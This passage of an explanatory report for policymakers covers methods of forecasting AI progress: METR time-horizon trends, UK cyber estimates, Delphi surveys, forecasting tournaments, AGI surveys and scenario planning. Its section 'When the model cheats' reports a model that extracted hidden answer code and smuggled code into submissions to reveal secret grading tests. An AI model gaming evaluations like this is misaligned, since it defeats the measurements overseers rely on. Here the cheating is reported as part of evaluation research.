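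The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. An official who wants to hand work to a model will usually care more about the 80% horizon, but some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. One of the original paper's main authors estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

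### Extending the trend by three years

If the horizon doubles every $T$ days, its value at a later date $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{(t - t_0)/T}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon on the starting date $t_0$. A sensible period to try is 1,096 days, the three years between required updates of the US research plan. In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, and the fit to all models since 2019 has a doubling time of 196.5 days. Dividing 1,096 by 196.5 gives 5.58 doublings, and $2^{5.58}$ is about 48. The fits that start later give much more.

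| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in 1,096 days | What 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | About 48 times | Six weeks of work |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | About 330 times | Eleven months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | About 5,300 times | 14 years |

These numbers show how much the projection depends on the fit, and none of them is a forecast. All three rows use the same recent models and differ only in how many older ones they include, yet the highest result is 110 times the lowest. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the middle row, and that range alone implies growth of anywhere from 110 to 1,200 times. It gives no interval for the last row, which uses the fewest models. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous task set, the fit since 2024 had a doubling time of 108.9 days, which implies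 growth of about 1,100 times.

The horizon scale may exaggerate growth at some task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so a fit that starts in that year begins in the range where horizons grow more easily, and some of the acceleration since then may be an effect of the scale.

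In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Its software had penalised steep curves, making the fitted curves too flat, so those for strong models crossed 50% at longer tasks. The January doubling times predate this correction, but a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress on the fastest trend. Errors in the starting value affect a projection less than errors in the doubling time, which compound.

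This is a reason to ask when AI will reach a given level rather than how much it will improve by a given date. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, which is about five doublings from 320 minutes. On the three trends, models would reach that level between 14 and 32 months after Claude Opus 4.5. An adviser could say that all three trends reach month-long software tasks before a plan written at the start of the period is due for its update. A forecast of improvement by "between 48 and 5,300 times" would be much harder to plan around.

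These projections hold only if the pace stays the same, and there are arguments that it will slow down and that it will speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent pace to companies putting a rapidly rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share cannot rise forever. On the other hand, an AI that could do any task a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so doubling times might have to shrink at some point. There is little data on how fast they would shrink. The METR note from January points out that, in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing the assumption about this rate can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

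### Britain's three estimates in six months

UK AISI applies the same method to cyber tasks, partly to help governments prepare. It uses the 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, far fewer than the 100 million it allows in its simulated network attacks. With this limit, the results understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do, but without it, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

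In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In May it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends, but it did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 23 times if it doubled every 8 months, and about 200 times if it doubled every 4.7 months. A ministry that used the November figure in a three-year plan would have been relying on an estimate that the government's own testers replaced within three months.

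The February estimate seems fairly robust for the period it covers. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The AI Security Institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons, which come from different tasks. The agreement between the two series is better evidence of rapid growth than either series alone, but only of past growth. The institute calls its curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

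The government's public advice omitted this caution. In a warning to businesses about AI-assisted attacks, officials said that AI capability was doubling roughly every four months, IoT Insider reported. The institute had measured the length of certain cyber tasks under a token limit. A business might reasonably conclude from the warning that AI customer service or AI accounting was also improving at that speed, but the cyber tests provide no evidence of this.

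UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and covers chemistry and biology as well as cyber. AISI was still promoting this first edition on its website at the end of July 2026. It has apparently not published a second edition or a newer doubling time for cyber tasks, so the May update is the latest public British figure.

### Too few long tasks

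METR published its January table with a larger task set, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February METR called the new set "nearly saturated", and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks takes people longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on the task length at which the best models' success rate begins to fall, and estimates for those models rely on the assumed shape of the curve instead.

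Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had forced the fitted curve to be shallow, and removing them let the curve steepen and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

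A small number of tasks can also change the estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the same model's horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. For most other models the change was only 5 to 10%.

The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Comparing earlier estimates with real times suggests that four out of five estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might well take 5. In noisy data, the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated. METR thinks that correcting for this might reduce the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though it is very unsure.

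The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR's published intervals support this view. Its estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 has an interval from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours. Such intervals matter much more for a change of pace inferred from the latest two or three models than for a trend that spans several years and many models.

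### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use for marking.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
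|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure is fair because the model has not shown it can do the task, but it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding these attempts avoids that guess but removes most of the evidence on the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a way to the goal, which is useful for assessing an AI that might attack a network but not for judging whether it can write software.

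The highest of the three values is 24 times the lowest. That difference equals about 13 months of progress on the fastest of METR's trends and about two and a half years on the slowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was probably sensible, but it means METR used the trend to help interpret the measurement that was supposed to test the trend.

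### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. Most jobs are messier, because people work with colleagues, rely on what they already know about a project, and often have to decide what needs doing. In METR's own tests, agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

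The horizon also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require seeing and using a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. But the trends were similarly exponential, so the growth rate may carry over to other fields better than the horizon itself.

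*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, argues that the benchmark misleads planners. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

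Part of this gap comes from the human timings. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. That still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. More importantly, he claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, the projections get the growth rate wrong, and that error compounds. But staff choose which tasks to give an AI, and they may hand over harder and vaguer ones as it improves. Success rates could then stay flat while the models got better. Five months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether growth was slower or the tasks got harder.

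METR has tried to close the gap with a broader set of tests, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where a task requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This matters to governments that fund research, since choosing worthwhile questions is much of a researcher's work.

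### When two measures disagree

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It depends less on any single set of tasks than METR's series does, and it has risen more steadily. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year over the previous two years.

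Among the models METR has measured, about five index points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam. By that rule of thumb, a rise from 150 to 167, though only 11% on the index, is a tenfold increase in task length, and 14 points a year is a doubling about every 130 days. This is almost exactly METR's doubling time since 2023, and considerably longer than its doubling time since 2024. Over three years, the index trend would imply that task length grows about 340 times, compared with 5,300 times under METR's fastest fit.

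Anthropic's own version of the index shows a different trend from the public one. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026 and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research.

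Both findings can be true. Anthropic's series includes unreleased models, while Epoch AI's follows models that outsiders can test. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could appear to show a single jump at Mythos, and that only the unreleased ones reveal a steeper trend. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would steepen its own trend without advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

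METR itself has substantial reservations. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

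An adviser with two conflicting measures would do better to tell the minister what each one covers, and whether the difference affects the decision at hand, than to average them. An average of a software test and a broad index has no clear meaning. A programme to help hospitals patch their software is worth starting whichever trend is right. The case for a ten-year investment in training programmers depends heavily on which trend is right and on how far AI's performance in real work lags behind its test results, so it might be better to fund the training in stages.

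The adviser can also say in advance what would settle the disagreement. If the best public score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach about 181 in September 2027. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic spread to the whole frontier, the score would reach about 195 by then.

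## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and their accuracy

Testers can project a trend only where they have several years of measurements. Many questions in a research plan have none, such as when AI will become good at choosing research topics or which country will train the most chip designers. For these, governments ask people for forecasts. Japan surveys thousands of researchers about every five years, while American and British intelligence officials have preferred contests that score forecasters on accuracy.

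### A Delphi survey, round by round

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions at least twice, usually anonymously, and see the group's answers between rounds. Japan's government began its first large Delphi survey in 1969 and published it in 1971, according to Cuhls (2016). The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the ministry for education and science, has run the survey since its fifth edition.

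For NISTEP's 11th survey, in 2019, seven panels with a total of 74 members agreed on a list of 702 technologies that might arrive by 2050. NISTEP then ran an online questionnaire from 20 February to 25 March, which 6,697 people answered. They rated each technology's importance to Japan and the country's competitive position, and chose policies that would help. They also estimated when the technology would first work somewhere in the world, mostly by picking a five-year band such as 2031 to 2035.

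In May and June, NISTEP showed the same people the totals and asked them to reconsider their answers. This time 5,352 replied, about a fifth fewer than before.

The second round most clearly affects the expected dates. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, studied how answers changed between rounds of the previous survey. The range of expected dates narrowed for about half the topics, and for about a fifth the expected date moved later by two or three years.

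Agreement among the experts doesn't show that their dates are right. Some move towards the majority because they learn something new from the totals, others because they doubt themselves when they see that they are alone. People with unusual views may also be more likely to drop out. NISTEP partly addressed this problem by also analysing the first-round answers, because an opinion that later disappears may point to an innovation that most of the field has overlooked.

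The 12th survey, held in the summer of 2024, covered 836 topics and the period up to 2055. According to the invitation, NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), only people who answered the first round could take part in the second. A notice from NISTEP (2024) encouraged recipients to tell others about the survey, so the respondents were volunteers with some expertise rather than a random sample of Japanese scientists. By then, the field called "ICT, analytics and services" in the 2019 survey had AI in its name.

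### What became of the old predictions

Few governments have forecasts old enough to check. In Japan, groups of experts have reviewed the early surveys and judged whether each technology now exists, as Yokoo describes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation that has carried out parts of the surveys, compared the results about 20 years after each survey.

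| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the topics came true at least in part. Counting only fully realised topics, the fifth survey's rate is 10%. The fully realised share fell from each survey to the next, perhaps because later panels chose harder topics or later judges were stricter, but the percentages alone can't show which.

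They also give little information about timing. A technology that the panel expected in 2000 but that arrived in 2009 counts as a success in a 2011 check. On the other hand, the surveys' forecasts extend 30 years ahead, so some unrealised topics still had ten years to go.

A later check of the fifth to seventh surveys used a more careful procedure. Reviewers gave each topic a first rating, then searched for published evidence on those they thought realised. They sent topics they could not judge objectively to a network of experts, and settled the final ratings largely in meetings. According to the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), this also allowed them to ask why some technologies had failed to appear. Those reasons may be more useful to a research ministry than the percentages.

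A survey run every five years can miss rapid changes in expert opinion about AI. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted two NISTEP researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), to search all the surveys since 1971 for AI topics. The 11th survey closed more than three years before ChatGPT came out and the 12th opened a year and a half after it, so the series did not record expert opinion during the years when it probably changed most.

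### How the results enter Japan's science plans

Japan's forecasting surveys relied on the Delphi method up to the sixth, in 1997, according to Japan SPOTLIGHT (2015). The organisers of the eighth survey wanted to contribute directly to the third Basic Plan, one of the five-year plans that set Japan's general science policy, but judged that a consensus about dates was not enough. According to *Future Science & Technology in Japan toward the Year 2035*, they added a study of social and economic needs, a search of publication databases for fast-growing research fields, and scenarios by individual experts.

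NISTEP told respondents that the 12th survey would serve as evidence for the Basic Plan too. The survey's second round was scheduled to finish in September 2024. The plan runs on a five-year cycle and the next one was due to start in 2026, so the officials drafting it had time to use the answers.

Showing that the answers changed a plan is harder. If a ministry funds a technology that the panel rated highly, it may have done so because it read the survey or because the same scientists had recommended the technology elsewhere. For *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, Yoda (2010) interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007. The experts could say how much influence they thought their work had, but most would not have been present when officials settled the budget.

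### How a forecasting tournament keeps score

In a forecasting tournament, people answer questions like those on Metaculus by giving the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. They can change their probabilities whenever they learn something new.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

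Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 70%, and it happens. The first scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ and the second $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

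The score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. The score can also reward updating early if organisers score every day that a question is open. If the event happens after 100 days, a forecaster who moves from 50% to 90% on day 20 averages about 0.06, and one who waits until day 80 averages about 0.20.

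Averaging people's forecasts usually helps. The average of 20% and 70% is 45%, which scores 0.30, better than the 0.365 that the two forecasters score on average. Because the penalty is squared, an average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score. Organisers can also give more weight to people with good records. If the second forecaster counts three times as much as the first, the combined forecast becomes 57.5% and scores 0.18. Weighting by record works only if people with good records also tend to forecast well on the next question.

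### IARPA's tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested these ideas on a large scale. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* describes the aim as finding better ways to gather, weight and combine judgments about world events. IARPA paid five university teams to compete in four forecasting tournaments. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as Russia's president in 2012. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers.

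The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This figure overstates the method's skill, because many such questions are about unlikely events, and a forecaster can get those right by always saying no. The method also outperformed the simple average of a control group, which is more informative.

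AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, collects further comparisons from Philip Tetlock in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the project, says it beat the other universities by 30 to 70%, and beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30%. These percentages seem to refer to Brier scores, so a 30% improvement on a score of 0.20 would be 0.14. Tetlock was on the winning side, but IARPA's published scoring rule made it difficult to invent a success.

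The project called its best volunteers superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary participants looking 60 days ahead. Three hundred days is still less than a third of the three years between required updates of the US research plan.

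### What the American and British platforms ask about AI

The US government has struggled to make forecasting routine. When the National Intelligence Council was about to try a crowd forecasting platform again, Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that earlier efforts had failed "for bureaucratic reasons".

Outside programmes partly filled the gap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started Foretell in 2020. The University of Maryland launched its successor, INFER, in 2022 with seed money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. RAND, a research organisation, relaunched INFER in 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department among its readers. RAND's researchers and the policymakers they support supplied the questions on its platform.

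According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, forecasters considered which countries would lead in AI research, chips, software and talent. One question in its *Forecasted Questions* was whether the US government would enact a law to regulate AI before 1 January 2026. These topics matter to a foreign ministry or a trade negotiator, but they are mostly about competition and politics, so forecasts about them provide only indirect evidence of what AI systems will be able to do.

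The RAND Forecasting Initiative had ended by August 2026. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. Researchers can still study the accuracy tables and the history of each scored question, but officials can no longer request new forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* had suggested RAND's team as one of two that could build a new forecasting programme for the intelligence agencies.

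Britain runs its own forecasting platform inside the government. Penn Global's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes its first year, from April 2020. About 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, and about 200 of them took part regularly. There were 30 to 40 questions open at any time, and participants could use only public information to answer them. The office responsible for standards in British intelligence assessment manages the platform, so its main readers are presumably the analysts who write assessments for ministers.

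In February 2023, INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, then compare the answers. The experiment was sensible because two crowds that agree give an official more confidence than either does alone, unless they agree only because they read the same news.

Critics often complain that questions with a clear answer in six months are too small for policy. Foretell's organisers responded by writing three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations, then breaking each into short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario was becoming more likely (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). The method depends on choosing the right questions, and nobody can score that choice. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic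 Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) makes the more modest claim that forecasting should complement traditional analysis rather than replace it.

### How well forecasters have done on AI

The best current evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public.

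*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

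The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, a little slower than METR's trend for all models since 2019. They seem to have relied on the long-run pace, or expected a slowdown, when recent models were improving much faster. The forecast's final error also depends on what METR reports by the end of the year, and the best models are hard to measure with its tests.

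In the same panel, experts expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings, which would take about six months at the 4.2-month doubling time that UK AISI calculated from METR's data. Even the superforecasters' date implies that progress will slow considerably.

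The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed.

A reader's comment on that post gives some reason to see the jump as smaller. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, but together they had solved three different ones, so the new model raised the number solved by at least one AI by just two. The forecast was still too low, because it was about the best single model and amounted to roughly two problems out of 15.

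Forecasters in FRI's earlier tournament, in 2022, also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025, giving the two groups Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading. One error proves little about a forecaster, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that officials should treat the median forecast of a benchmark score as too low. In its post on the programming test, FRI concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

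Naam's company data suggest that success on real work lags well behind benchmark scores, so experts who underestimate AI's benchmark scores don't necessarily underestimate its effects on the economy by as much.

### Why nobody can score an AGI date yet

AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate most of the models in current use.

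A forecast that an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2042 can't be given a Brier score until the event happens or the year ends, and even then the score would reflect a single result. Short-term questions can be scored sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 people answered both long-term and short-term questions, and 38 of the short-term ones had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. A government therefore can't yet use a good record on next year's benchmarks to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to believe. The institute expects to learn more from the questions that resolve in 2030.

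AI Impacts' surveys put AGI 45 years away in 2016, 37 years away in 2022 and 18 years away in the latest survey, so the forecast wait has shrunk much faster than time has passed. Sceptics suspect that experts always put AGI comfortably far away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters usually put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast. The latest AI Impacts forecast fits that pattern, but the two earlier ones do not.

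### How wording and panel choice move the answers

| Survey | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% chance by 2098 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms leading professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at limited cost | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
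| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person | Median answer three to five years away |

The dates in the first two rows come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. This is odd, because a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job. AI Impacts isn't sure why they differ, but thinks the different definitions and questions may contribute. The gap is a reason for planners not to use either date to decide when to pay for retraining.

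The last row shows the effect of a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. The poll is so small that it is weak evidence about the field, but it shows that some researchers apply the term to present systems.

FRI's median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 on these answers is therefore about 40% (80% of one half), not the 50% that readers may assume. That chance passes 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

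FRI made this kind of mistake itself. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the results, wrote that experts saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23 in every 100 colleagues will say "rapid" sees almost no chance that the panel as a whole will say so. After readers pointed out the error, FRI restored the question's original meaning in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

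Definitions matter just as much for risks. In a Delphi study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A minister who hears "catastrophe" may think of the deaths, but a wave of fraud that caused losses above $100 billion would also count.

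Survey results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading academic venues in 2023, and 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. Including more of them might make the forecast dates earlier, because industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger, though these leaders also have products to sell. The low response rate may be less of a problem, because when AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey, most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

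### Two camps behind one average

A panel's median forecast can describe an outcome that few of its members expect. FRI asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The top quarter of experts said 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. A health ministry that planned for 30% might build too little clinical trial capacity if the first group is right, and too much if the second is. It would do better to see both figures and ask what each group believes about, for example, how quickly regulators can approve drugs.

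FRI reports such divisions and collects written reasons for the forecasts, which is a good response to the criticism that averages hide disagreement. The divisions can still be lost when others summarize the findings as one number. FRI also hopes to learn which forecasters have been most accurate on near-term AI questions and what they believe about other topics. Given the results of its 2022 tournament, this may show who is better at forecasting benchmarks but not which camp is right about 2040.

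### AI systems as forecasters

Governments may soon have a cheaper source of forecasts. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found no statistically significant difference between several AI models and superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving.

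A contest in the summer of 2026 avoided this problem by having people and AI answer the same new questions. Metaculus' team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

AI forecasters could answer hundreds of questions for an advisory committee as small as NAIAC. But a government revising a research plan mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how much more likely a safe medical robot becomes by 2030 if the government doubles the budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago FRI found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI think current systems still trail the best human forecasters on conditional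 questions, and they are preparing a new test.

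## Scenarios and international scientific reports

When experts disagree, scenario writers describe several possible futures instead of averaging the forecasts, usually without saying how likely each future is. An international scientific report also has to deal with disagreement, because governments with different views of AI must all be able to accept it as a fair account of the evidence.

### Building a set of futures

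The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote its first AI scenarios for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its report *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which sets out these scenarios, is dated January 2024 but was published 15 months later.

The office first chose five factors that were very important to the future of AI and hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and international cooperation. It then gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030. For ownership and access, the extremes are a market that a few companies control and one where anyone can obtain powerful models. This gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations.

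The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations it judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative, and the office wrote a story about each.

The experts chose the five futures for variety, so they do not each have a 20% chance. The office also left out any action by the British government, and it avoided mostly pleasant futures because officials need problems to test a policy against. The five are therefore gloomier than a fair sample of what might happen. The think tank CFG notes that foresight for technology governance still lacks standard frameworks, so another team could well start from the same evidence and choose different futures.

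The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the set in June 2026, with help from UK AISI and the science ministry. The office made job losses and AI use separate factors, bringing the total to six, and added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth. It also lowered one older scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 on a five-point scale. That scenario had represented moderate progress in 2023, but by 2026 it represented a slowdown.

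### Trying a plan in each future

Suppose the British tax authority wants AI to answer half of its telephone calls by 2030, using a model rented from an American company (the plan is invented). Officials would ask how it fares in each of the five futures:

- In Slow Burn, AI handles well-defined requests but people still have to step in now and then, so the authority saves less than it hoped.
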